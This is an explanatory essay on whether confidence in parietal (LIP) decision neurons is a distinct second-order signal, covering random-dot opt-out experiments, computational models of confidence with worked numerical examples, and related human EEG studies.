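# Is confidence in parietal decision neurons a distinct second-order signal?

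## The monkey experiment and the question it raises

In perceptual decision-making, an animal uses uncertain sensory input to make a choice. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that the choice is correct, or behaviour that depends on such an estimate. Neuroscientists have studied both in macaque monkeys that judge which way a field of dots is moving. Many of their recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex whose neurons fire more as evidence builds for an eye movement to a particular place.

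Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, reported that the activity of the same LIP neurons predicts both which direction a monkey will choose and whether it will decline to choose when offered a smaller, certain reward. Declining seems to express low confidence, so the neurons that carry information about the choice also seem to carry information about how likely it is to be right.

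LIP may hold only the evidence about the dots, and confidence may be one way of reading that evidence. Or the brain may hold a further signal about the decision itself. A signal about the world or the action, such as the direction in which the dots move, is usually called first-order. A signal about the system's own decision or state, such as how likely its judgement is to be right, is called second-order.

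### The random-dot task

The monkey keeps its gaze on a point in the middle of a screen. Two targets appear on opposite sides, followed by a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots drift together towards one target, and the rest jump about at random. The monkey answers with a saccade, a quick eye movement, to the target it thinks the dots are drifting towards. It gets a drink only if it is correct.

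Experimenters set the difficulty by varying motion coherence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, define coherence as the probability that a dot reappears 40 milliseconds later displaced in the direction of motion, rather than at a random location. Their experiment mixed coherences of 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2 per cent in an unpredictable order. The direction is easy to see at the highest coherences. The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* compares the zero-coherence display to dancing snowflakes, and a slightly higher coherence to the same snow with a hint of wind. At zero coherence there is no correct answer, so the experimenter picks one direction at random to reward.

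Anthony Movshon developed this stimulus, and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge it. A single dot seldom makes two coherent jumps in a row, so the monkey cannot solve the task by following one dot and has to pool motion over space and time. The two possible answers also stay the same at every difficulty, so a researcher can follow one cell from trials the monkey almost always gets right to trials where its accuracy is close to chance. If experimenters had made the task harder by bringing the two directions closer together, different neurons would have become relevant on hard trials.

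The task comes in two versions. In one, the experimenter controls how long the dots stay on, and the monkey must then wait through a delay before answering. During the delay, the monkey has seen all the evidence but has not yet moved its eyes. In the reaction-time version, the monkey answers as soon as it is ready, so the researcher can measure how long the decision took.

### From moving dots to a decision variable

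The evidence comes from the motion areas, the middle temporal area (MT) and the neighbouring medial superior temporal area (MST), whose neurons respond to the direction of motion. An MT neuron that prefers rightward motion fires faster as rightward coherence increases and slower as leftward coherence increases. Its firing is also noisy, so its rate varies between trials at the same coherence. When the motion is weak, left-preferring cells sometimes fire faster than right-preferring cells even though the dots are moving right, and the monkey then tends to answer incorrectly. The same noise accounts for choices at zero coherence. According to *Decision-Making and Consciousness*, the monkey's choice on those trials follows chance fluctuations in the dots and neurons that happen to favour one side, rather than being a guess.

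A simple rule turns this activity into a choice. At each moment, subtract the firing of the left-preferring pool from the firing of the right-preferring pool:

e(t) = R(t) − L(t)

Then add up these differences for as long as the evidence lasts:

V(T) = e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T)

The decision variable, V, is the running total of evidence for one option against another. A positive V leads to a rightward choice and a negative V to a leftward one. An accumulator is a process that adds up noisy evidence in this way until the total reaches a bound or the evidence stops. Adding helps because after n independent samples the signal is n times as large but the noise is only √n times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves with the square root of viewing time.

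An invented example shows why this bears on confidence. On one trial, the differences over five successive moments are +4, −2, +3, +1 and −1. They total +5, and the choice is right. On another trial they are +9, +6, +8, +7 and +5, which total +35, and the choice is the same and again right. Noise alone could easily have produced the +5 but is much less likely to have produced the +35. The sign of V gives the choice, and its size carries information about whether the choice is correct.

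*Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (Shadlen and Kiani, 2013) explains why LIP was an obvious place in the brain to look for such a total. LIP receives input from suitable visual areas and projects to structures that control eye movements, and its neurons can keep firing for seconds while a monkey holds back a planned saccade. Each neuron has a response field, a patch of visual space, and fires when the monkey plans to look there. Experimenters put one of the choice targets in that patch and the dots somewhere else, so the neuron's activity while the dots are moving is not a visual response to the dots.

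While the monkey watches the motion, the average firing of these neurons rises with evidence for the target in their response field and falls with evidence for the other target. Stronger motion makes the rise steeper. In the reaction-time version, firing reaches about the same level shortly before a saccade to the target in the response field, whether the decision was fast or slow. Researchers take this level to correspond to the bound. A separate population of LIP neurons does the same for the opposite target, so the physiology looks more like a race between two accumulators than like one total that moves up and down.

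Shadlen and Kiani suspect that LIP is one of many areas that represent a decision variable (DV), and that it does so here only because the monkey's problem amounts to choosing where to look. They also insist that "the DV is not the decision". The decision variable combines evidence with other influences, such as elapsed time and the value of the options, and other neurons have to read it out to detect that it has reached a threshold, calculate certainty, or start a movement. By the definitions above, V is a first-order signal, but the status of whatever calculates certainty from it is much less clear.

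### Letting the monkey decline

Monkeys cannot rate their confidence on a scale, so experimenters use an opt-out task, in which the animal may decline the risky judgement for a smaller, certain reward. Kiani and Shadlen offered this option as a third target, the sure bet, on a random half of trials. It appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots had vanished. The monkey could not know while watching the motion whether it would get the offer, so it had to form a judgement about direction on every trial.

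The payoffs give the animal a reason to use the offer selectively. The sure bet paid roughly 80 per cent of the reward for a correct answer. If p is the probability that the direction choice is correct, the risky option is worth p on average and the safe one about 0.8. A monkey that cared only about the size of its drinks should therefore opt out whenever p falls below about 0.8. (Errors also brought a short time-out, which pushes the ideal cut-off a little higher.)

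Monkeys have a reason to opt out when they are unsure, but they could have learned a cruder rule, such as taking the sure bet whenever the dots look like a mess. Accuracy on trials with the same coherence and viewing time can distinguish these possibilities. If a monkey responds only to how difficult the display looks, its opt-outs on these trials will be unrelated to whether it was about to make a mistake, and its accuracy when it declines the sure bet will match its accuracy when the bet isn't offered. If it responds to the strength of the evidence it obtained on each trial, it will opt out of the trials it is most likely to get wrong, and its accuracy on the rest will be higher than when the bet isn't offered.

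Monkeys show this rise. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* that it holds even when exactly the same dots are replayed. The stimulus cannot explain why a monkey opts out on one replay and not on another, so opting out must depend on something that varies inside the animal. This is the main reason for treating the opt-out as a sign of low confidence.

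### One quantity or two

The accuracy test doesn't establish what internal information the monkey uses to decide when to opt out. An animal that took the sure bet when V was close to zero, and otherwise looked at the target V favoured, would opt out more on hard trials. It would also be more accurate when it declined the sure bet, even on identical replays. But it would be using only evidence about the dots.

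Kiani and Shadlen favour an account of this sort. In their view, the size of the decision variable and the elapsed time together map directly onto the probability of reward, so they see no need for a metacognitive explanation, in which the animal monitors its own mental processes. They add that an animal that consciously feels uncertain might still base that feeling on signals like these.

The opposing argument is that betting requires more than V itself. A circuit has to ignore V's sign, account for time, and compare the result with the value of the sure bet. The output of that calculation is a different quantity from V, even if V is its main ingredient. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, go further and distinguish models that use one internal state for both choice and confidence from models that use a separate state to infer how well the decider did.

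A second-order task does not guarantee a second-order signal, but the shared term can make this dispute look settled. In human experiments, psychologists call the perceptual judgement the first-order task and the confidence rating the second-order task. The review *Metacognition* likewise describes second-order judgements as often concerned with the certainty of a first-order mental state. However, *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* observes that both first-order and second-order information could influence human confidence ratings, and that only second-order information is truly metacognitive. Both kinds of information could also influence whether the monkey chooses the sure bet.

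### What "distinct" can mean

Whether confidence is a distinct signal depends on what "distinct" means, and people who disagree about the answer may be using the word differently.

A confidence signal is distinct in location if it is carried by different neurons from those that carry the choice, whether in LIP or in another area. Recordings and lesions provide the most direct evidence on this. If the same cells carried both signals, the confidence signal would not be distinct in location, but it could still be distinct in the other ways, because one population of neurons can carry several quantities at once.

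A signal is distinct in information if it predicts correctness beyond what the choice signal predicts. Whether a signal meets this test depends on what counts as the choice signal. If the choice signal is just the outcome, left or right, then the size of V meets it, since +35 and +5 lead to the same outcome with different chances of error. The test is stricter if the choice signal is V itself, because the candidate signal must then improve the prediction even when the full decision variable is known.

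The signal is distinct in content if it represents the decision rather than the dots. Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016), in *Confidence and certainty*, make a related distinction. They reserve "confidence" for the probability that a decision is correct, and "certainty" for the probabilities that the brain assigns to everything else. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, describes the contrast in terms of reference frames. Uncertainty about the tilt of a line is world-centred, whereas confidence in one's judgement of the tilt is self-centred.

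These two contents are hard to tell apart in the dots task because their probabilities are usually the same. Suppose the evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that the dots are moving right, and the monkey chooses right. Its choice is then also 90 per cent likely to be correct. Now suppose its eyes slip and land on the left target. The dots are still 90 per cent likely to be moving right, but the choice is only 10 per cent likely to be correct. A signal about the decision should track the 10 per cent figure, while a signal about the dots should track the 90 per cent figure. On trials without slips, a neuron's correlation with accuracy cannot show which of the two signals it carries.

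Three imaginary neurons show how a signal could be distinct from V in location, information or content alone. The first sits in the frontal cortex and copies V from LIP, so it is distinct only in location. The second sits in LIP, among the cells that carry V, and fires in proportion to the time since the dots appeared. Slow accumulation suggests weak motion, so a given value of V is less reliable when it took longer to build, and combining this neuron's firing with V better predicts whether the decision is correct. The neuron is distinct in information, but its signal is about elapsed time, not the decision. The third is also among the LIP cells that carry V. It fires according to the size of V regardless of sign, and other circuits use it only to settle whether to take the sure bet. Its firing can be worked out from V, so it adds no information. It is arguably about the decision's chance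 of being right, though the strength of that argument depends on one's theory of what makes a signal a representation.

None of these meanings is specific to brains, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) compares human confidence with that of large language models. Most of these models are transformers, networks that process text in small units called tokens. For each token, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and every layer reads it and adds to it. The model computes its answer from this vector. If the same vector also predicts whether the answer is correct, we can again ask whether that prediction comes from the evidence for the answer or from a separate signal about it.

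## How confidence could be computed, with and without a second stage

Models of confidence differ in what they use to calculate it. In the simplest models, the only input from the trial is the number that determined the choice. In the most elaborate, a second stage combines separate evidence with the observer's choice. The models predict much of the same behaviour, and all of them can account for some results that look like self-monitoring. Small numerical examples show where their predictions differ.

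### One sample for both choice and confidence

Signal detection theory reduces the evidence on each trial to one number, x. Across trials, x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of +μ when the dots move right or −μ when they move left. The observer compares x with a criterion of zero and chooses right if x is above it and left if x is below it.

The same number indicates how likely the choice is to be right. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, the odds of rightward motion equal the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x:

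odds = exp[−(x − μ)²/2σ²] ÷ exp[−(x + μ)²/2σ²]

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and most of the terms cancel:

log odds = [(x + μ)² − (x − μ)²]/2σ² = 2μx/σ²

As with the running total V, the sign gives the choice. The size now gives an exact probability that the choice is correct:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−2μ|x|/σ²))

If μ and σ are both 1, a sample of 0.5 gives log odds of 1 and confidence of 0.73, and a sample of 2 gives log odds of 4 and confidence of 0.98. At x = 0 the observer is guessing, and confidence is 0.5. Confidence can never be lower than that, because any sample that favoured left would have produced a leftward choice. This kind of observer can therefore never conclude that its choice was probably wrong.

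People are usually less confident when they have made an error. The one-sample model predicts this, so it isn't necessarily a sign that they monitor their own decisions. With σ fixed at 1, strengthening the stimulus from μ = 0.5 to μ = 2 raises the average distance of x from the criterion from 1.01 to 2.06 on correct trials. On errors the distance falls from 0.64 to 0.37, because noise that pushes x across the criterion on an easy trial seldom pushes it far. If an observer bases confidence on this distance, confidence will be lower on errors than on correct trials, and as the stimulus gets stronger it will rise on correct trials and fall on errors. Fleming and Daw simulated models with one internal sample and models with two, and all of them produced this pattern, so finding it in an experiment doesn't favour either kind.

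### Why the same total can mean less when it took longer

Signal detection theory has no place for time. To add it, suppose that the decision variable V grows at an average rate k, called the drift, and picks up one unit of noise variance per unit of time. After time t, V has an average of +kt or −kt and a variance of t. Putting these into the formula above gives

log odds = 2(kt)V/t = 2kV

If every trial were equally difficult, a total of 1 would warrant the same confidence whenever the observer reached it, because time cancels out of the calculation. Time matters because the experimenter mixes easy and hard trials and the observer doesn't know which kind it is facing.

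Suppose the drift is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the total has reached 1. If the observer knew that the motion was weak, the log odds would be 1 and confidence 0.73. If it knew that the motion was strong, they would be 4 and 0.98. Its actual confidence should lie between these figures, depending on how probable strong motion is. Given V and t, the weight of each drift is proportional to

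e^(−k²t/2) × (e^(kV) + e^(−kV))

At t = 0.25, this makes the probability of strong motion 0.68. At t = 2 it is only 0.07, since strong motion would by then have carried the total to about 4. Confidence is therefore

- at t = 0.25: 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.73 = 0.90
- at t = 2: 0.07 × 0.98 + 0.93 × 0.73 = 0.75

The evidence is the same in both cases, but the late total probably came from a weak stimulus. The two figures also hold if the decision ends as soon as V reaches a bound at 1. Every decision then ends with the same total, so only time distinguishes a good bet from a poor one. Kiani and Shadlen's account of opting out relies on this sort of mapping from evidence and time to confidence.

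In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) tested whether people use time in this way. Six people judged whether dots were moving up or down. They answered with a single eye movement to one of two bar-shaped targets, and showed their confidence by where along the bar they looked. For a given motion strength, they were less confident when they had taken longer, and for a given response time, they were more confident when the motion was stronger. Both effects also appeared on trials that replayed an identical sequence of dots.

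Slow decisions are usually less accurate, though, so the participants' confidence might have reflected accuracy rather than response time. To separate the two, the experimenters inserted a brief reversal into half of the trials with 0 or 3.2 per cent coherence. For 160 milliseconds, the screen showed the preceding frames in reverse order, which roughly cancelled the evidence they had supplied. On those trials, the five people who did this version responded about 223 milliseconds later on average, with no detectable change in accuracy, and their confidence fell by about as much as the longer response times predicted.

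The cancellation was only approximate, because the reversed frames could not undo the noise that keeps accumulating inside the brain, and accuracy fell slightly. But in four of the five people, confidence fell more than the drop in accuracy would explain, so people very probably use elapsed time itself to judge their confidence. That doesn't show that they represent their own decision, since they would only need to track the time since the dots appeared.

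### The evidence for the losing option

If a decision ends when a single total of the evidence reaches a fixed bound, time is the only guide to confidence. That cannot fully explain the results for people whose confidence depends on motion strength even at a fixed response time. Race models have one accumulator for each direction, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice. The winner's final level contains no information about how close the choice was, because it is always at the bound. The loser can finish anywhere below its bound, so its final level can guide confidence in addition to time.

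According to the balance-of-evidence hypothesis, which the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed in the 1970s, confidence depends on how far the losing accumulator lags behind the winning one. In a simple case, this gap is exactly what an ideal observer would use. Suppose that motion drives one accumulator at +k and the other at −k, with independent unit noise in each. Then

log odds = 2k(V_winner − V_loser)

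With k = 0.5 and a bound at 1, confidence is 0.62 (log odds of 0.5) if the losing accumulator has reached 0.5, and 0.95 (log odds of 3) if it is at −2. If difficulty varies between trials, time also matters, for the same reason as before.

In Kiani and colleagues' model, confidence is the probability of being correct given the losing accumulator's level and the decision time. They suggest that the brain learns this mapping from experience. They fitted the model's parameters only to people's response times, and those parameters then predicted accuracy and the shape of the curves relating confidence to motion strength. How much the losing accumulator contributes depends on how independent the two accumulators are. If their inputs were perfect mirror images, the loser's level would be the same at the end of every decision and would add no information.

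Five of the six participants were more confident about their errors when the motion was stronger, whereas signal detection theory predicts the opposite if confidence depends on distance from a criterion. Participants were also more confident about fast errors than slow ones. The race model, which uses time as well as evidence, reproduces both trends. Kiani and colleagues had participants report choice and confidence simultaneously so that they could not reconsider after choosing. They caution that the trend with motion strength might weaken or reverse if people rated their confidence later.

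None of the models so far needs a signal about the decision as an input. The loser's level is evidence for the rejected direction and is already part of the decision variable, so it adds information to the choice alone but not to the full decision variable.

### A separate sample, and the choice as evidence

In Fleming and Daw's framework, one internal sample, X_act, determines the action, and another, X_conf, informs the judgement of confidence. Their three classes of model differ in how the two samples are related.

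In a first-order model, which is signal detection theory as set out above, the choice and confidence use the same sample. In a post-decisional model, the confidence sample is the sample that drove the choice plus later evidence, including evidence still passing through the visual system when the person responded. In a second-order model, the two samples are separate but correlated, because they come from the same stimulus but carry partly different noise. The observer has no direct access to the sample that drove the choice, and has to infer it from the confidence sample and its own choice.

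Fleming and Daw compare this with judging someone else's decision. Suppose a friend and I both watch the dots, and she presses "right" when I thought they were moving left. Her answer makes me less sure of my impression, because she would have been unlikely to press "right" if the dots had clearly been moving left. The weight I give her answer depends on how good her eyesight is and how much the same flicker on the screen affects us both. In the second-order model, an observer uses its own action as evidence in the same way.

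Suppose both samples have averages of ±1 and unit noise, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The observer has chosen right, but its confidence sample is −1, which favours left.

1. Start with the sample alone. The log odds are 2 × 1 × (−1)/1 = −2, so the probability that the dots are moving right is 0.12.
2. Ask how likely a rightward choice would be in each case. If the dots are moving right, the expected value of the deciding sample is 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0, so the chance that it was above zero is one half. If they are moving left, its expected value is −1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 1) = −1. Its remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87, so the chance that it was above zero is about one in eight.
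3. Combine them. A rightward choice is about four times as likely if the dots really are moving right. This multiplies the odds by four, from 0.135 to about 0.54, and the probability becomes 0.35.

The observer concludes that it has probably made a mistake. If it had chosen left with the same confidence sample, its confidence would be 0.93. If the confidence sample were exactly zero, favoring neither direction, confidence in the choice would still be about 0.72, because the observer knows that its choices are usually right.

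| | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines confidence | The sample that drove the choice | That sample plus later evidence | A separate, correlated sample and the choice |
| Confidence in a choice of "right" when the confidence sample is −1 | Cannot arise | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Can confidence fall below 0.5? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does having chosen affect confidence? | No | No | Yes |

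People detect their own errors within a fraction of a second and without feedback, so the simplest first-order model can't fully explain human confidence. But this doesn't establish a second-order process, because an observer who kept gathering evidence after responding would also detect errors. In the post-decisional model, confidence in the example is 0.12 rather than 0.35 because the confidence sample already contains everything the choice could reveal. The second-order model differs in that the choice itself affects confidence.

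It predicts that people who rate their confidence after choosing will distinguish their correct answers from their errors better than people who rate it beforehand, and will be less confident overall. Fleming and Daw point to an experiment by Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń as a test. It asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who decided first did distinguish their correct answers from their errors better. They were also less confident, but not by a statistically reliable amount. In another experiment, Fleming and others applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Pulses that conflicted with a person's response lowered confidence on correct trials, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy stayed the same. Both findings fit the idea that people use their own actions as evidence,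 though making a choice could also alter confidence by prompting people to think harder about the question.

In this model, raising the correlation between the samples while the noise stays the same makes errors harder to detect, because the confidence sample tends to be wrong when the sample that drove the choice is wrong. At a correlation of 1, with equal noise, the model becomes first-order and the observer never detects an error. With a lower correlation and a precise confidence sample, the observer can have more information when judging the choice than when making it. Fleming and Daw report that human data often show this pattern, with confidence separating right answers from wrong ones better than task accuracy would allow under signal detection theory.

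Fleming and Daw leave open whether the brain uses two separate systems to implement the second-order model. The two samples could sit in parallel pathways, but the confidence sample could also be the activity of the same neurons at a later moment, or a noisy copy of the deciding sample elsewhere. Even a single accumulator qualifies if it leaks, because the choice then carries information about evidence that has since faded, and a rational observer should take that information into account. Location alone therefore cannot settle whether a computation is second-order. But of the models considered here, only the second-order model has the observer draw an inference about its own decision process, which gives it the best claim to second-order content.

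### Noise that affects only confidence

Two people who are equally good at a task can differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. To explain this, many models add noise after the choice. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, propose a specific source for it. Their model, called CASANDRE, starts like signal detection theory, with a decision variable V_d and a criterion C_d. Confidence then depends on

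V_c = |V_d − C_d|/σ̂

where σ̂ is the observer's estimate of how noisy its decision variable is. On average the estimate is correct, but it varies from trial to trial. Boundy-Singer and colleagues call the size of this variation meta-uncertainty, since it amounts to uncertainty about one's own uncertainty. The observer reports high confidence when V_c exceeds a second criterion.

Suppose the decision variable lies 2 units from the criterion and its true noise is 1. An observer that estimates the noise at 0.8 gets V_c = 2.5, while one that estimates it at 1.6 gets V_c = 1.25. With a confidence criterion of 1.5, the first reports high confidence and the second low confidence, although they had the same evidence and made the same choice. An observer with high meta-uncertainty often misjudges its noise in this way, so its confidence reports are a poor guide to which of its decisions are reliable.

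Boundy-Singer and colleagues fitted the model to data from 19 people who had sorted tilted patterns into two categories. The patterns varied in contrast, so some were much harder to see. They compared versions of the model using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Analysts usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence. Compared with a version that based confidence on raw distance from the decision criterion, dividing that distance by estimated noise improved the score for all 19 people, by a median of 1,179.5. Letting the noise estimate vary improved the score again for all 19, by a median of 285.2.

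Meta-uncertainty also behaves like a stable trait. Fourteen people did the same task twice, about a month apart, and the estimates of their meta-uncertainty from the two sessions correlated at 0.78. Among 20 people who judged both the average tilt of a series of patterns and the average of a series of numbers, the estimates from the two tasks correlated at 0.64.

The model predicts that meta-uncertainty increases with the number of noise levels in an experiment, because the observer has more levels to confuse. If every trial is equally noisy, the observer can learn that one noise level and stop estimating it. Across six experiments, with 160 people and 243,000 trials, meta-uncertainty did rise with the number of levels. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the trend is suggestive, but it's hard to see why noise in giving a rating would produce it.

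Boundy-Singer and colleagues conclude that confidence comes from a hierarchical process, in which one stage makes the choice and another estimates how reliable it is. The larger of their two comparisons gives this limited support, because it only rules out an observer who ignores reliability. The signal detection formula, 2μx/σ², also divides by noise, so a first-order observer that knew σ on each trial would adjust for contrast too. The need for a variable estimate of reliability is stronger evidence, because it means that confidence can change while the decision variable stays the same. Some step in the calculation must therefore affect confidence without affecting the choice.

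Whether this step counts as second-order depends on what σ̂ estimates. It could estimate how blurred the picture is, which is a property of the stimulus, or how much the observer's own decision variable fluctuates. The equation is the same in both cases. Fits to behaviour also don't always show where the noise enters. Shekhar and Rahnev had proposed that the criteria for confidence vary from trial to trial, and CASANDRE fit the data they had collected only as well as their model did.

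### Does confidence have its own accumulation?

If a separate process computes confidence, it should be possible to detect it running after the process behind the choice has stopped. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (Balsdon et al., 2021) describes a task designed to do this. Twenty people watched sequences of striped patches, shown at about three per second, and judged which of two overlapping categories the tilts came from. In the first part, they answered as soon as they felt ready. In the second, they saw the same sequences again but had to wait for a cue to answer, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each sequence in the second part stopped two patches before the earliest point at which the person had answered it in the first part, at their usual point, or four patches after their latest.

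Taking two patches away made people less accurate. Adding four or more barely helped, as if they had already decided and were ignoring the rest. A model in which people secretly commit to a choice once the evidence reaches a bound fitted their choices better than one without a bound. Adding a bound did not improve the fit to their confidence ratings, and the last four patches of the long sequences clearly influenced those ratings. Participants seem to have stopped gathering evidence for the choice but continued for confidence.

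The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). Activity over the motor cortex showed that in long sequences people were preparing their response more than a second before they could give it. Balsdon and colleagues then looked for signals that tracked the accumulated evidence, but did so less accurately when people's answers differed from an ideal observer's. Signals towards the back of the head were linked to the choice and tracked the evidence less precisely during the last four patches of long sequences. Another set of signals was linked to confidence and did not lose precision. These signals probably came from the superior parietal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes, although localising EEG on a template brain gives only approximate positions.

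"Separable" here means partly dissociated rather than independent. The researchers compared several architectures using the Bayesian information criterion, another score that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. A model that used exactly the same evidence for choice and confidence scored 18,275 in total. A model that processed the stimulus entirely separately for each was no better, at 18,289. In the best model, which scored 17,516, choice and confidence share the same noisy samples, but confidence weights them differently over time, continues to be computed after the choice, and picks up extra noise when the person gives a rating.

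Another group reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using moving dots. Fourteen people each completed 2,160 trials, in which they had up to 1.5 seconds to choose left or right. The dots then kept moving until the participant gave a rating on a six-point scale from "certain left" to "certain right", within either 0.7 or 3 seconds. The researchers compared models in which the original accumulation of evidence continues after the choice with models in which confidence has a separate accumulation, whose starting point doesn't depend on how much evidence the first had gathered.

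Behavioural data could not distinguish the best versions of these two accounts, since the Bayesian information criterion favoured separate accumulation by an average of only 3 points. The researchers turned to the centro-parietal positivity, an EEG signal that builds up over the back of the head as people gather evidence. It rose higher on trials that people later rated with more certainty, and this difference began about half a second before the choice. Simulations of one continuing accumulation reproduced the difference, while simulations of a separate accumulation showed almost none before the choice.

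The result depends on the assumption that the decision bound falls over time. With a fixed bound, every choice would end with the same total, leaving little difference to carry into later confidence. The researchers' fits indicated that the bound fell as the deadline approached, so quick choices ended with stronger evidence than slow ones. Continued accumulation carries this difference into the confidence rating. However, the EEG signal was larger when people had to rate quickly, while both accounts predicted that it would be smaller.

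Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. In the patch task, people had to view more than a second of further evidence after committing to a choice, which gave the two processes time to diverge. In the dots task, they rated their confidence on average only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after choosing, although the dots remained visible. The rating scales may matter too. On a scale from "certain left" to "certain right", people judge the dots again, and continuing to add up evidence for left and right is a natural way to do so, whereas on a scale from 1 to 4 they judge how likely their choice is to be correct.

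The rest of the disagreement comes from which models each group tested. The dots researchers rejected a model in which confidence is computed without the evidence used for the choice. Balsdon and colleagues also rejected full separation, and in their preferred model confidence and choice share evidence. The single-accumulation model preferred for the dots task has a separate rate of accumulation after the choice, separate bounds and additional noise in the rating. Both groups therefore ended up with shared evidence and some processing that affects only confidence. They still differ over whether confidence has its own running total while the choice is forming, and fitting the partly dissociated model to the dots data would test this directly.

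The two groups' EEG results are also compatible. Like the dots researchers, Balsdon and colleagues found that the centro-parietal positivity rose more steeply before confident choices. The dots researchers judged their models by this signal alone, and it can't show whether other parts of the brain were tracking confidence separately.

Recordings from inside the skull suggest that a single accumulation process in a model may involve several brain areas. *Pre- and post-decision signals of certainty in changing minds* (Barttfeld, Comay and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Goueytes and others of 24 people with epilepsy, who judged moving dots while electrodes in their brains recorded activity. In the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions, accumulation-like activity tracked confidence up to the decision. In the insula, a region folded beneath the cortical surface,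 similar activity continued afterwards. A model with accumulation before and after the choice reproduced people's decisions, confidence ratings and changes of mind. Evidence accumulation that looks continuous in behaviour could therefore pass from one area to another around the time of the choice. The later confidence signal would then be distinct in location, even though the same kind of calculation produced it.

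## Single neurons in the opt-out task

Several kinds of model can produce the same bets, so behaviour alone can't show what an animal uses to decide when to opt out. Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from neurons in LIP while two monkeys chose between a direction and the sure bet.

The dots moved for 100 to 900 milliseconds, and the monkey then waited 1.2 to 1.8 seconds for the signal to answer. On trials with a sure bet, its target appeared 500 to 750 milliseconds after the dots disappeared. The experimenters set the size of the sure bet's drink so that the monkeys would opt out often enough for analysis.

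Because the sure bet was offered so late, a monkey that gave up on a difficult display would have had to guess whenever the offer didn't come. This forces the monkey to keep usable information about direction, which is a slightly weaker requirement than settling on an answer.

The monkeys completed 150,558 trials. They opted out more often when the motion was weak or brief. They were more accurate when they declined the sure bet, at almost every motion strength and duration. This was also true when the dots were identical, which the experimenters tested in 114 of the 200 sessions by replaying the same dots on half of the trials at each motion strength.

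### Firing before the offer

The experimenters recorded 70 LIP neurons that kept firing while a monkey remembered where it was about to look. As usual, they placed one direction target in the neuron's response field. They placed the sure-bet target at right angles to the line between the two direction targets.

After the dots appeared, firing dipped briefly, then rose or fell depending on the coming choice and stayed at the new level through the delay. Before opt-outs, it stayed between these two levels. When the motion was towards the neuron's target, firing in the last 200 milliseconds before the sure bet appeared was lower before opt-outs than before choices of that target. The difference was about 20 per cent of the neuron's firing rate just before the dots appeared. With motion the other way, firing was about 18 per cent higher before opt-outs than before choices of the opposite target.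 The monkey did not yet know whether it would get the offer, so these differences can't reflect a plan to take it.

A neuron's average firing rate before opt-outs can be intermediate even if its rate is high or low on every trial. Suppose a neuron fires at 40 spikes per second before one direction choice and 20 before the other, with a variance of 25 around each. If opt-out trials were an even mixture of these two states, their average would be 30, but the distance between the states would raise the variance to 125. If firing on opt-out trials instead varied around 30, the variance would be about 25. Kiani and Shadlen found that the variance before opt-outs was significantly smaller than the variance of the pooled direction choices, and a simulation that resampled the direction trials gave the same result.

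The test rules out that opt-outs were ordinary, fully formed choices that the monkey happened to abandon, but they could still have been a mixture of two weaker leanings. In the invented example, a mixture of states at 33 and 27 would give a variance of only 34.

### How much one neuron predicts

Stronger motion changes LIP firing and also makes opting out less likely, so the two could be correlated without any closer connection. To check this, Kiani and Shadlen fitted an equation for the odds of opting out on each trial:

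log odds of opting out = β₀ + β₁|z| + β₂c + β₃t + β₄ct

Here z is how far the neuron's firing was from its average, in standard deviations, c is the motion coherence and t is the duration. β₁ was reliably negative, meaning that the further the firing was from its middle level, in either direction, the less likely the monkey was to opt out. Because the equation includes c and t, β₁ would have been zero if firing predicted opt-outs only because both depend on the stimulus. Fluctuations in firing also predicted opt-outs on the trials with identical dots.

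The effect is small. Even before controlling for the stimulus, the probability of opting out varied only between about 38 and 46 per cent with a single neuron's firing. Kiani and Shadlen expected a weak relationship because many neurons presumably govern the behaviour together. That is reasonable, but recordings from one cell at a time can't show how well the whole population would predict opting out.

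How fast firing built up during the motion also predicted opting out. The build-up rate was only weakly correlated with firing during the delay (r = 0.10), and each measure improved the prediction when added to the other. Kiani and Shadlen connect the build-up rate with decision time, which also affects confidence. But the result doesn't require two separate sources of confidence. A neuron's spike count over 200 milliseconds is a noisy measure of the evidence represented by the population, so a second noisy measure of the same evidence would also improve the prediction.

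### The accumulation model and the conclusion

Kiani and Shadlen then asked whether a single accumulation of evidence could explain the bets. Their model has three free parameters: how strongly motion drives the decision variable, the height of the bound, and the confidence level below which the animal opts out. They fitted the parameters to accuracy on trials without the sure bet and to the frequency of opt-outs. The model accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in accuracy and 97 per cent of the variance in opt-out frequency.

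Kiani and Shadlen did not fit the model to accuracy on trials where the monkey declined the sure bet, but the model predicted that accuracy, accounting for 95 per cent of the variance. The average path of the model's decision variable roughly resembled the recorded firing, and they attributed the mismatch to neurons they had not recorded.

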